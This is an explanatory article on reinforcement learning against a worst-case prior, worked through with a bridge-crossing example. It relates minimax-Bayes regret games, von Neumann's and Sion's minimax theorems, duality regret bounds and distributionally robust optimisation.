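# Reinforcement learning against a worst-case prior, and its relation to robust control and distributionally robust optimisation

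## Unknown environments, priors and games against nature

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting, observing what happens and adjusting to the rewards it receives. Usually it starts without knowing its environment. In the Bayesian approach, the designer specifies a probability distribution, called the prior, over the environments that seem possible, and the agent tries to act well on average under it. The designer must choose this prior, often with little to base it on. Jorge (2023) remarks in *Priors and uncertainty in reinforcement learning* that the choice often affects an algorithm's performance considerably and that researchers have not studied it much.

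One approach is to let an imagined opponent, traditionally called nature, choose the prior so that the agent does badly. The designer looks for the policy that performs best under the worst prior nature could pick for it. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for learning agents. Two neighbouring fields use a similar opponent. Robust control, a branch of engineering, designs controllers that keep working under bounded disturbances. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for decisions that do well under the worst probability distribution in a set, which is typically built around a best estimate. Whether the three problems are equivalent depends on how the game is set up.

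### Environments and policies

An environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward for each state and action, and a horizon $T$, the number of rounds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each environment is one fully specified process, and the model class is the set of environments that the designer treats as possible. In their theory, Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the states and actions finite and the horizon fixed, and assume that the agent knows the rewards, so only the transition probabilities are unknown.

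A traveller can cross a river by a bridge, which is either sound or weak, or take a long detour. Crossing the bridge gives a reward of 10 if it is sound and 0 if it is weak, and the detour gives a reward of 3 either way. The model class has two members, one for each kind of bridge. The traveller knows the rewards for reaching the far bank and for falling into the water, but doesn't know which outcome crossing the bridge leads to.

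A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be deterministic or randomised. A memoryless policy uses only the present state (and, with a fixed horizon, the number of rounds left), whereas a history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen and done so far. Memory is useful when the environment is unknown, because the history is evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent doesn't need memory in a known environment, since some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal there.

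The utility of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is its expected total reward. Under a prior $\beta$, the designer averages that figure over the model class:

$$U(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],\qquad U(\pi,\beta)=\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu)\,U(\pi,\mu).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and an integral replaces the sum when the model class is infinite.

### Priors, posteriors and the price of acting optimally

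Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) point out in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* that a prior can mean two things. It may express the designer's belief about a single unknown environment, or it may describe the actual distribution from which environments are drawn. A 50/50 prior on the bridge could mean that the traveller has no idea whether this particular bridge is rotten, or that half the bridges in the district are. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the interpretation affects whether the prior could be wrong and what "wrong" would mean.

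Once data $D$ arrive, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior:

$$\beta(\mu\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid\mu)\,\beta(\mu)}{\sum_{\mu'}P(D\mid\mu')\,\beta(\mu')}.$$

Suppose that the traveller can look at the planks before deciding, and that 80% of weak bridges and 20% of sound ones show cracks. From a 50/50 prior, the probability that the bridge is sound falls to 0.2 if there are cracks and rises to 0.8 if there are none. Crossing is then worth 2 on average with cracks and 8 without, so the best plan is to take the detour if there are cracks and cross otherwise. That plan earns 5.5 on average, compared with 5 for always crossing.

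The plan with the inspection is a small example of a Bayes-optimal policy, the history-dependent policy with the highest utility under a given prior. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because a policy that gathers information scores higher whenever the information adds more utility than gathering it loses. Jorge describes the standard way to compute such a policy, which is to enlarge the state to include the whole history. Bayes' theorem determines how the posterior changes after each observation, so the enlarged process has known dynamics and can in principle be solved like any other known Markov decision process.

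The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, because every action and every possible next state opens a new branch. With two states, two actions and five rounds, there are 682 histories at which the agent might have to choose. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each of them, so there are $2^{682}$ such policies, a number with 206 digits. The same problem has only 1,024 deterministic memoryless policies. Working backwards from the last round avoids listing the policies, but the calculation still has to visit the histories, and there are far too many of them at a horizon of a few dozen rounds. Some multi-armed bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and has no state to keep track of, have an efficient exact solution, but researchers use approximations for most other problems.

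### Regret

Utility measures how much the agent gets. Regret measures how much it misses, compared with someone who knew the environment from the start. Write $U^*(\mu)$ for the best utility that any policy attains in $\mu$. Regret, and its average under a prior, which goes by the name of Bayesian regret, are then

$$R(\pi,\mu)=U^*(\mu)-U(\pi,\mu),\qquad L(\pi,\beta)=\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu)\,R(\pi,\mu).$$

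For the traveller who has to choose without inspecting anything, the numbers are these:

| Action | Utility, bridge sound | Utility, bridge weak | Regret, bridge sound | Regret, bridge weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Under a 50/50 prior, crossing has a utility of 5 and the detour has 3, so the traveller should cross. A traveller who always knew the truth would average 6.5 (10 half the time, 3 the other half). Bayesian regret is this average minus the utility of the policy, which gives 1.5 for crossing and 3.5 for the detour, so crossing is also the better choice by this measure. The two measures agree because the 6.5 doesn't depend on what the traveller does. For any fixed prior, the policy that maximises utility also minimises Bayesian regret, so a designer can use whichever is more convenient. This equivalence no longer holds once nature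 chooses the prior, because the fully informed traveller's average then depends on nature's choice.

The best choice here depends on the prior. If the bridge is sound with probability $p$, crossing has expected utility $10p$, so it beats the detour only when $p$ is above 0.3. A traveller who assumes 50/50 odds for lack of a better estimate will cross, and if the bridge is unsound, will get 0 instead of the detour's 3.

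### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A pure strategy is a single move, such as rock, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. A player who commits to a pure strategy will lose if the opponent finds out, but a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average, even if the opponent knows the probabilities but not the chosen move.

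Moving second, with knowledge of the other player's strategy, never hurts. If one player maximises a payoff $K$ and the other minimises it, then

$$\max_{\xi}\min_{\eta}K(\xi,\eta)\;\le\;\min_{\eta}\max_{\xi}K(\xi,\eta),$$

where $\xi$ and $\eta$ are the mixed strategies of the maximiser and the minimiser. On the left the maximiser commits first, on the right the minimiser does. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, says that the two sides are equal whenever both players have finitely many pure strategies. Their common number is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0. When a game has a value and both players have strategies that secure it, neither gains anything by finding out the other's strategy, so both can settle on them.

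With infinitely many strategies the theorem can fail. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives a simple case in which each player names a positive whole number and the larger one wins. If the first player commits to a lottery, the second can name a number so large that the first will almost never exceed it. Whoever commits first therefore loses nearly every time, so the two sides of the inequality are −1 and 1, and the game has no value. Later theorems recover equality under extra conditions. Jorge states Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem, which requires that both players choose from convex sets (any blend of two allowed choices is also allowed), that at least one of the sets be compact, and that the payoff have a suitable shape and some continuity. Model classes in reinforcement learning are often infinite, since a transition probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so a designer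 can't assume that the game has a value.

In this scheme, nature's pure strategies are the environments, and its mixed strategies are probability distributions over environments, or priors. Choosing the worst prior for the agent therefore means playing a mixed strategy against it. The agent's pure strategies are its deterministic policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that every lottery over deterministic policies is equivalent to a policy that randomises as it acts, so the agent's mixed strategies are random policies.

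### From Wald's statistics to learning agents

The correspondence is older than reinforcement learning. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, set out the basic theory for single-stage experiments in 1939, and by 1945 he had recognised the link with von Neumann's games. His 1950 book covers multi-stage experiments and makes the design of the experiment part of the decision. In one example, a buyer must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting only some of the units. Nature picks the proportion of defectives, the buyer picks the rule for sampling and deciding, and nature's payoff is the buyer's risk, which is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the cost of inspection.

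Wald acknowledged that one can hardly say nature *wants* the buyer to lose. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who doesn't know nature's choice to behave as if nature wanted the experimenter to lose. He also gave an argument that doesn't depend on this attitude. Under fairly general conditions, if a decision rule is neither Bayes-optimal for some prior nor a limit of such rules, then some rule that is one or the other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result comes from the mathematics of games, but one can use it without believing that nature is hostile.

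He also showed that, under weak restrictions, a rule that minimises the maximum risk is Bayes-optimal for the prior under which the lowest achievable average risk is highest. He called this prior least favourable. If a rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and its worst-case risk is no greater than its average risk under that prior, then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. The rule is minimax because any other rule has at least as high an average risk under that prior, and a rule's worst-case risk can't be below its average.

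Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a decision-maker who at each stage can either stop and act or take another observation at a cost. They characterised the best procedure in general and gave an explicit solution for two actions, random sampling and linear costs. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, credits the paper with the general structure of optimal learning from data that arrive sequentially, which is close to a reinforcement learning agent's task. The paper has a section on the theory of games, but Kleine Buening and colleagues judge that it treats Bayes and minimax solutions without combining them.

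In 1952, J. L. Hodges and E. L. Lehmann proposed a compromise that keeps the prior but limits the worst-case risk. The same idea can be applied to regret in the bridge example. A traveller who trusts the 50/50 prior but won't accept an expected regret above 2.5 in either case would cross with probability 5/6 and otherwise take the detour. This compromise suits designers who only partly trust the prior, as many do.

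Kleine Buening and colleagues take the version with a fully adversarial prior, chosen without seeing the agent's policy, from James Berger's 1985 textbook on decision theory. This version is well studied for simple statistical problems such as linear regression, where the worst prior is sometimes the one with maximum entropy, roughly the most spread-out. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid showed in 2004 that the maximum-entropy prior need not be the worst even when the decision-maker chooses just one experiment before estimating something. A learning agent chooses an experiment in every round, so its designer cannot assume that a uniform prior is the worst case. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis extended the game to Markov decision processes in 2014 and found procedures that seemed workable for small problems, but none that were useful for larger ones.

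### What the designer has to settle

Training an agent this way involves three choices. The first is the payoff, because utility and regret lead to different games. In the bridge example, nature can keep utility low just by making the bridge weak, but to keep regret high it must leave the traveller unsure whether the bridge will hold. The second is how to limit nature. An unrestricted worst-case prior may be too implausible to take seriously, so designers commonly require nature to choose from a restricted collection of distributions, called an ambiguity set. The third is what nature disturbs, which could be the prior over whole environments, the transition probabilities in each state, or the motion of the system at every step. Robust control starts from the last of these.

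The problem also depends on when nature makes its choice. A traveller who inspects the planks learns something if nature fixed the bridge beforehand, but much less if nature may swap the bridge after the inspection. Once the rules are complete, the next step is to compute an exact or approximate solution, which again involves the tree of histories, but now the prior can change too. The policy then needs testing on priors other than the one it trained against. The designer also has to decide what to claim for the policy. Preparing for the worst bridge in a model class of sound and weak bridges gives the traveller a guarantee about those bridges, but not about one that is sound in the morning and gives way in the afternoon.

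## Setting the payoff and checking that the game has a solution

In the game that Kleine Buening and colleagues define, the agent chooses a policy and nature chooses a prior, and neither sees the other's choice. Nature then draws one environment from its prior, and the agent acts in it until the horizon. With utility as the payoff, the agent looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\beta}U(\pi,\beta).$$

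The formula lets nature respond to the policy, although in the game nature must choose without seeing it. This makes no difference if the game has a value. Otherwise, no policy can guarantee the payoff the agent could get by responding to the worst prior, so finding that prior doesn't tell the designer what a policy can guarantee. The designer therefore needs to define the payoff and check that the game has a value before computing anything.

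### Utility and regret as payoffs

Suppose the bridge example had a third environment, a flood, in which the bridge and the detour both end in the water and the traveller gets 0 either way. If the payoff is utility, nature can always pick the flood. Every policy then guarantees exactly 0, so all of them count as optimal and the traveller learns nothing about how to behave at an ordinary bridge. Kleine Buening and colleagues call such solutions absurd and point out that, more generally, nature could make all rewards zero if it were free to use any prior. Knowing the reward function in advance doesn't always help, since nature may still be able to choose transitions that never lead to a rewarding state.

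Using regret as the payoff removes this difficulty. Even a traveller who knows about the flood earns nothing in it, so every policy has a regret of 0 there and nature gains nothing by picking it. To cause regret, nature must choose environments in which a better-informed traveller would have done better. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore focus on regret.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply the same game to an agent that must cooperate with teammates it has never met. Each possible line-up of teammates acts as an environment, and nature picks the distribution over line-ups. They consider utility the better payoff when results must never fall below some threshold, as when a surgical team tries to minimise casualties. Regret suits a designer who wants to avoid doing much worse than was possible.

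Regret has its own weakness. Suppose some travellers come to a locked gate instead of a bridge, with a reward of 50 behind it. The lock has 1,000 possible codes, and the traveller gets one attempt. If all codes are equally likely, no policy has an expected regret below 49.95. That figure becomes the worst case for the whole model class, and since no choice at a bridge gives a regret above 7, minimax regret doesn't constrain what the traveller does at bridges. Using regret removes the influence of environments where there is nothing to earn, but not of those where a reward exists and the agent can't find out in time how to get it. A designer has to leave such environments out of the model class or accept that they may determine the result.

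### Solving the bridge game

Without the flood and the gate, only the sound and the weak bridge remain. Let the traveller cross with probability $q$, and let nature make the bridge sound with probability $p$. The expected utility is

$$U=10pq+3(1-q).$$

If $q$ is above 0, nature's best choice is $p=0$, which leaves the traveller with $3(1-q)$. The traveller should therefore choose $q=0$, the detour, which earns 3 whatever nature does. Any prior under which the bridge is sound with probability 0.3 or less limits the traveller to 3, because crossing is then worth no more than the detour. The game therefore has a value of 3, with one optimal policy and a range of worst-case priors.

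With regret as the payoff, the traveller's expected loss is $7(1-q)$ at a sound bridge and $3q$ at a weak one. Crossing more often reduces the loss at a sound bridge and increases it at a weak one, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

$$7(1-q)=3q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=0.7,\qquad\text{regret}=2.1.$$

Nature chooses $p$ by a similar calculation. Under its prior, crossing has a Bayesian regret of $3(1-p)$ and the detour has $7p$. The traveller would choose the option with the smaller regret, so nature does best by making the two equal. This happens at $p=0.3$, where both are 2.1. No policy has a Bayesian regret below 2.1 under this prior, and a traveller who crosses with probability 0.7 never has an expected regret above 2.1, so the value of the regret game is 2.1.

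The traveller's policy has the same regret in both environments. In their earlier work on the game, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis linked whether the game has a value to whether it has an "equalising" policy like this one that is also optimal for some prior. The regret only has to be equal across the environments that nature uses. If we add the flood back to the model class, the traveller still crosses with probability 0.7 and nature still doesn't use the flood, where the regret is 0.

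Protecting against regret lowers the traveller's worst-case utility. The traveller who randomises earns 7.9 on average if the bridge is sound but only 0.9 if it is weak, whereas the detour always earns 3. The regret of 2.1 is also an average over the traveller's coin toss. At a weak bridge, the actual regret is 3 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The detour is therefore better for a traveller who must avoid falling into the river.

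The same arithmetic appears in medicine and public policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies how to choose whom to treat when a hidden factor may have influenced who received treatment in the data. The data then give only a range for the treatment's effect. If that range includes both benefit and harm, neither treating nor withholding treatment is always better, and minimising the worst-case regret can lead to randomising, which balances the regret from the two possible mistakes. If the gain from acting can range from $-b$ to $a$, the regrets balance when the probability of acting is $a/(a+b)$. At the bridge, the gain from crossing instead of taking the detour is between −3 and 7, so this probability is 0.7.

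Randomising can also be optimal when the payoff is utility. Suppose there are two bridges, exactly one of which is sound, and no detour. A well-informed traveller earns 10 in either environment, so regret is always 10 minus utility and the two payoffs give the same game. The traveller should toss a fair coin, because anyone who always picks the left bridge gets 0 when the right one is sound. The utility game in the original example has a deterministic solution because the detour is a safe option.

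### Why the best response to the worst prior is not enough

An agent trained to be Bayes-optimal under the worst-case prior may not learn the minimax policy. In the regret game at the bridge, the worst-case prior makes the bridge sound with probability 0.3, and crossing and taking the detour are both Bayes-optimal under it. Crossing has a worst-case regret of 3, and the detour has a worst-case regret of 7. The minimax policy is a mixture of the two with a worst-case regret of 2.1, so a program that searches only deterministic policies will never find it. Such programs are natural to write, because every prior has at least one deterministic Bayes-optimal policy.

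Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a result that is easy to misread here. Write $\pi^*(\beta)$ for a Bayes-optimal policy under the prior $\beta$. For a finite model class,

$$\max_{\beta}L(\pi^*(\beta),\beta)=\min_{\pi}\max_{\beta}L(\pi,\beta).$$

On the left side, the policy can depend on the prior, while the right side requires a single policy for all priors. The two sides have the same value, but the Bayes-optimal policy under the worst-case prior need not be the minimax policy.

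A graph of the bridge game shows why. It plots Bayesian regret against the probability $p$ that the bridge is sound. The detour's regret is a line that rises from 0 to 7, and the regret of crossing is a line that falls from 3 to 0. The best response to each prior has the lower of the two regrets, so its regret rises to a peak of 2.1 at $p=0.3$ and then falls. A traveller who commits to one action has a regret above 2.1 for some priors. Crossing with probability 0.7 gives a horizontal line at 2.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the same shape for problems with finitely many policies, in which the worst-case prior lies at a corner where at least two best responses meet.

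The equality is also useful for checking an approximate solution. The Bayesian regret of the best response to any prior is a lower limit on the value, and the worst-case regret of any policy is an upper limit. A designer who has tried only the 50/50 prior and the policy of always crossing knows that the value is between 1.5 and 3. If the two limits are equal, the policy and the prior are both optimal.

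### Adding an inspection

Now suppose the traveller can pay 1 for an inspection that reveals whether the bridge is sound or weak. After inspecting, the traveller crosses if it is sound and takes the detour if it is weak.

| Policy | Utility, bridge sound | Utility, bridge weak | Regret, bridge sound | Regret, bridge weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
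| Cross with probability 0.7 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Inspect, then choose | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the regret game, the traveller should inspect. The only loss is the fee, so the regret is 1 in both environments. Under any prior that makes the bridge sound with probability between 1/7 and 2/3, the lowest expected regret the traveller can achieve is exactly 1. The peak in the graph has become a plateau, and the 50/50 prior, which was far from the worst case before, now lies on it. Inspecting is the only Bayes-optimal policy under that prior. Here a designer who finds a worst-case prior and trains against it does get the minimax policy, and the traveller doesn't need to randomise.

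In the utility game, the traveller still takes the detour. Nature makes the bridge weak, so an inspection would leave the traveller with 2 instead of 3. Any fee above zero would be wasted, because the traveller already assumes the bridge is weak. In the regret game, information is worth up to 2.1, the regret the traveller would otherwise face.

A learning agent explores for the same reason that the traveller inspects. If one environment is the worst for utility whatever the agent does, the maximin agent can prepare for that environment and has no reason to explore. Some utility games have no such environment. If exactly one of two bridges is sound, for example, an inspection that subtracts 1 from utility still raises the guaranteed utility from 5 to 9, so the traveller inspects under either payoff.

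### When the game has a value

Two facts about averages and lotteries account for most of the theory. The first concerns a nature that moves last. Whatever the policy, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that

$$\max_{\mu}R(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\beta}L(\pi,\beta).$$

A policy's Bayesian regret is its average regret over environments, so no prior can make it higher than the regret in the worst single environment. Nature can reach that maximum with a prior that puts all its weight on that environment. The proof needs such single-environment priors to be available, and they may not be if the designer limits nature to an ambiguity set. When they are available, the policy that minimises worst-case regret over environments also minimises worst-case Bayesian regret over priors. A designer who cares only about individual environments can therefore still use the Bayesian game.

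For nature to gain nothing by moving last, the game must have a value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it does, for both utility and Bayesian regret, when the environments, states and actions are finite in number, the horizon is finite and the agent knows the rewards. With a finite horizon there are finitely many histories, and so finitely many deterministic policies. The designer can in principle write the whole game as a table with a row for each deterministic policy $d$ and a column for each environment. If the agent picks row $d$ with probability $\sigma(d)$, then

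$$L(\sigma,\beta)=\sum_{d}\sum_{\mu}\sigma(d)\,R(d,\mu)\,\beta(\mu).$$

This is an ordinary matrix game, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The same holds for the utility game, with $U$ in place of $R$. Villin and colleagues reuse the argument for their teammates, since a finite group of possible teammates produces finitely many line-ups. This argument proves that a solution exists, but finding one by solving the matrix game directly is usually impractical because there are so many deterministic policies.

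In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo (2023) use the same proof for bandits whose rewards change over time. Here each column of the table is a sequence of hidden conditions, one for each round, which nature fixes before play begins. If there are finitely many sequences and possible observations, the table is still finite, so the game has a value.

The definition of regret matters more than one might expect. Bayesian regret compares the agent with someone who knows the environment. A less demanding comparison is with someone who knows only the prior and plays the Bayes-optimal policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the shortfall Bayes-optimal regret:

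$$R(\pi,\beta)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\beta)-U(\pi,\beta).$$

Bayesian regret is the sum of what the agent loses through a mistaken prior or a rough calculation and what even the Bayes-optimal policy loses from not knowing the environment. Under a 50/50 prior without inspection, the detour has a Bayesian regret of 3.5. Of this, 1.5 is unavoidable, and the remaining 2 comes from taking the detour when crossing was the better choice under that prior.

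A game with Bayes-optimal regret as the payoff generally has no value. If nature commits to a prior first, the agent responds with the Bayes-optimal policy and has a regret of 0. If the agent commits first, nature can respond with a single environment, where the comparison is again with someone who knows everything. At the bridge this gives

$$\max_{\beta}\min_{\pi}R(\pi,\beta)=0\;<\;2.1=\min_{\pi}\max_{\beta}R(\pi,\beta).$$

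Kleine Buening and colleagues' poster summarising their paper has the general inequality reversed. This must be a slip, since committing first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game. Their proof applies whenever the model class contains two environments with no optimal policy in common. If the inspection at the bridge carried no penalty, inspecting first would be optimal in both environments, so this game would have a value, namely 0.

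### Infinite model classes

If a transition probability can take any value from 0 to 1, the table has infinitely many columns. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extend the theorem to many such cases, including some with continuous states and actions. They describe each environment by a parameter $\theta$ and assume that the possible parameters form a compact metric space. For a set of numbers, compact means closed and bounded, as with the interval from 0 to 1. They also assume that regret is bounded and that, for each fixed policy, it changes continuously with $\theta$. Under these conditions,

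$$\inf_{\xi}\sup_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\xi}\,[R(\pi,\theta)]=\sup_{\beta}\inf_{\pi}L(\pi,\beta),$$

where $\xi$ is a lottery over policies. The symbols inf and sup replace min and max because there may be no best choice, only choices that come as close as one likes to a limit.

The proof checks the conditions of a general minimax theorem. Any mixture of two priors is a prior, and any mixture of two lotteries over policies is also a lottery over policies. The set of all priors over a compact metric space is compact. Because regret is bounded and continuous in $\theta$, a small change in the prior causes only a small change in average regret. That average is also linear in each side's probabilities, as it was in the finite table. The proof does not show that the set of policies is compact, so the theorem establishes that the two numbers are equal but does not guarantee that any single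 policy attains them.

These assumptions are easy to meet in small problems. With finitely many states and actions, a fixed horizon and known rewards, the utility of a policy is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. The best attainable utility is the largest of finitely many such polynomials, so regret is continuous and the theorem covers the class of all transition probabilities. With an infinite horizon, continuity can fail. Crossing the same bridge every day forever earns a good long-run average reward if the bridge never breaks, but an average of 0 if it has even a tiny chance each day of collapsing for good. Compactness can also fail, as in Wald's number-naming game, where the whole numbers that players can name have no upper limit.

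The theorem also requires that nature be free to use every prior over the parameters. In practice, designers often limit nature to a family with adjustable settings, commonly a product of Dirichlet distributions, which gives each state-action pair its own independent distribution over transition probabilities. With two possible next states, each of these is a beta distribution. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the game has a value when nature must choose from this family. The theorem for compact spaces doesn't settle the question, because a mixture of two such priors usually makes the unknown probabilities dependent and so falls outside the family.

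A one-shot example shows that the game may have no value. A traveller must cross one of two bridges, each with an unknown probability of holding, for a reward of 10. If nature could use any prior, it would make exactly one bridge sound, each with probability one half, for a Bayesian regret of 5. With independent beta priors, nature can't link the bridges in this way. If it commits first, the most it can do is come close to making each one sound or weak on a separate fair coin toss. An informed traveller then averages 7.5 and an uninformed one 5, so the regret is 2.5. If the traveller commits first, nature can choose beta priors that make one bridge almost certainly sound and the other almost certainly weak, which raises the worst-case regret to nearly 5 even against a traveller who picks a bridge at random. The regret depends on who commits first, so this game has no value. The Dirichlet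 game may still have a value for longer learning problems or other payoffs.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conjecture that the game generally has no value if the agent may use only deterministic policies. In the bridge problem without inspection, nature can guarantee a regret of only 2.1 if it commits first, but every deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of at least 3. With the inspection, both numbers are 1, so the game has a value. A general condition for telling which problems have a value under deterministic policies is still missing.

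Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, identifies a group of statistical problems in which deterministic rules are enough. A decision-maker runs a single randomised trial of several treatments, sees a result for each with continuous noise that can take any value, and must choose one treatment. Joo proves that the least favourable prior needs only one set of true effects for each treatment that might be the best. The Bayes-optimal rule for that prior is deterministic and unique, and it is also the minimax-regret rule. With two treatments it picks the one with the better result, but with three or more it may require stronger evidence for treatments with noisier results. The noise in the data can replace deliberate randomisation because a small shift in the decision threshold changes the probability of each choice only slightly.

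### Turning Bayesian bounds into worst-case bounds

When a game has a value, researchers can prove worst-case guarantees without finding the minimax policy. Suppose that for every prior, some policy has Bayesian regret at most $C$. Then nature cannot force a regret above $C$ by committing to a prior first. Since the order of play makes no difference, the minimax regret is also at most $C$.

Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues apply this reasoning to existing results on Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws an environment from the current posterior and acts as if it were the true one. For a bandit with $A$ arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and $T$ rounds, a known bound on the Bayesian regret is

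$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,A\,H\,T},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the best arm, a measure of how uncertain the prior leaves the agent about which arm is best. Whatever the prior, $H$ is at most $\log A$. Replacing $H$ with $\log A$ gives a bound that no longer depends on the prior, and duality turns it into a bound on the minimax regret. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, it comes to about 339, or 0.034 per round. In its dependence on $A$ and $T$, the bound exceeds the known lower limit by a factor of only $\sqrt{\log A}$. The authors treat linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the action, in the same way and come within a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ of the lower limit.

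Min and Russo use the same argument to extend their Bayesian bounds to changing environments, but they note that it is non-constructive. It shows that a certain level of performance is possible without supplying an algorithm that reaches it. Thompson sampling stays within the bound under each prior separately because it uses that prior. Duality implies that some policy, or lottery over policies, comes arbitrarily close to the same bound against all priors at once, but it doesn't identify one. In the bridge example, this would be like knowing the value 2.1 without knowing to cross with probability 0.7. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (Xu and Zeevi, 2023) offers a constructive alternative. Its algorithms solve an optimisation problem in each round to generate an artificial belief, then use that belief's posterior to act, so the designer never has to supply a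 prior.

The duality argument also requires a regret bound that holds for every prior, including priors under which knowing the transitions in one state helps predict those in another. Such a bound may not be available at the best possible rate for plain posterior sampling, which is the form Thompson sampling takes in Markov decision processes. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether posterior sampling attains minimax-optimal Bayesian regret under an arbitrary joint prior.

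Deriving Bayesian bounds from worst-case ones is easier and requires no minimax theorem, since a guarantee that holds in every environment also holds on average under any prior. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, use this to study rare, large losses. They measure these with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at a risk level of 0.95 is the average regret in the worst 5% of cases. They start from an existing algorithm that uses no prior and whose regret has only a small probability of exceeding a fixed level in any environment of the class. That probability remains just as small when averaged over a prior, and because total regret has a known maximum, the CVaR is bounded under every prior.

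The lower bound uses a difficult prior over problems with three states. In the starting state, one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a state that pays 1 in every remaining round, and each action is equally likely to be that one. With the number of states fixed, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in the horizon, the number of actions and the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic terms. They still differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/(1-\alpha))}$ in the risk level $\alpha$, which is about 1.7 at 0.95 and 2.6 at 0.999. CVaR isn't linear in the agent's lottery over policies, so the table argument doesn't show that this game has a value. Both bounds still hold whichever side commits first, because the algorithm behind the upper bound doesn't depend on the prior.

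## Keeping nature close to a chosen prior with distributionally robust optimisation

The worst prior in the unrestricted game may contradict what the designer knows. An ambiguity set $\mathcal{B}$ can prevent this by keeping nature close to a nominal prior $\beta_0$, the designer's best guess. The agent then looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\beta\in\mathcal{B}}U(\pi,\beta).$$

This is a problem in distributionally robust optimisation. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, write the general form as

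$$\min_{x}\sup_{P\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}[f(x,\xi)],$$

where $x$ is a decision, $\xi$ an uncertain quantity such as customer demand, $f$ the cost and $\mathcal{A}$ the ambiguity set. They describe it as a game between a decision-maker and an adversary who picks the distribution. The two problems coincide if $x$ is the policy, $\xi$ is the environment and $f$ is the policy's regret, or its utility with a minus sign, in that environment. Bayes-optimal regret doesn't fit, because the policy it uses for comparison changes with the prior, so the payoff isn't the average of a fixed cost.

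Textbook examples usually involve a single decision, such as how much stock to order, whereas here the decision is a whole history-dependent policy.

### From Bayesian learning to the unrestricted game

The radius of an ambiguity set limits how far nature may move from the nominal prior. At radius zero nature has no choice, and the solution is the ordinary Bayes-optimal policy. Much of robotics works with a radius of zero. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) review domain randomisation, in which a robot trains in many simulators that differ in friction, mass or motor delay. The robot is trained to achieve a high expected return over a distribution of simulators, which they interpret as representing uncertainty. Most methods draw the simulator's parameters once per episode, just as nature draws one environment in the game. The trained policies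 cope with a range of simulators, but the objective doesn't protect them if the distribution itself is wrong. In the basic formulation, the policy receives only the current state, so it can't use the history to identify the simulator, as a Bayes-optimal policy would.

At a large enough radius the set contains every prior, and the game is unrestricted again. The solution may stop changing well before that. Suppose the nominal prior at the bridge is 50/50, the traveller can't inspect anything, and nature may shift the probability of a sound bridge by up to $\varepsilon$. With regret as the payoff, crossing is the best policy for small $\varepsilon$, and its worst-case regret is $1.5+3\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the set reaches 0.3, the worst prior of the unrestricted game. For larger $\varepsilon$ the traveller crosses with probability 0.7, and the worst-case regret stays at 2.1. With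 utility as the payoff, the traveller also changes policy at $\varepsilon=0.2$, but switches to the detour.

The game can still have a value when nature is restricted in this way. If there are finitely many environments and histories, the payoff is still linear in each side's probabilities, so Sion's theorem applies whenever the set of priors is convex and compact. Balls around $\beta_0$ in the common distances are convex and compact.

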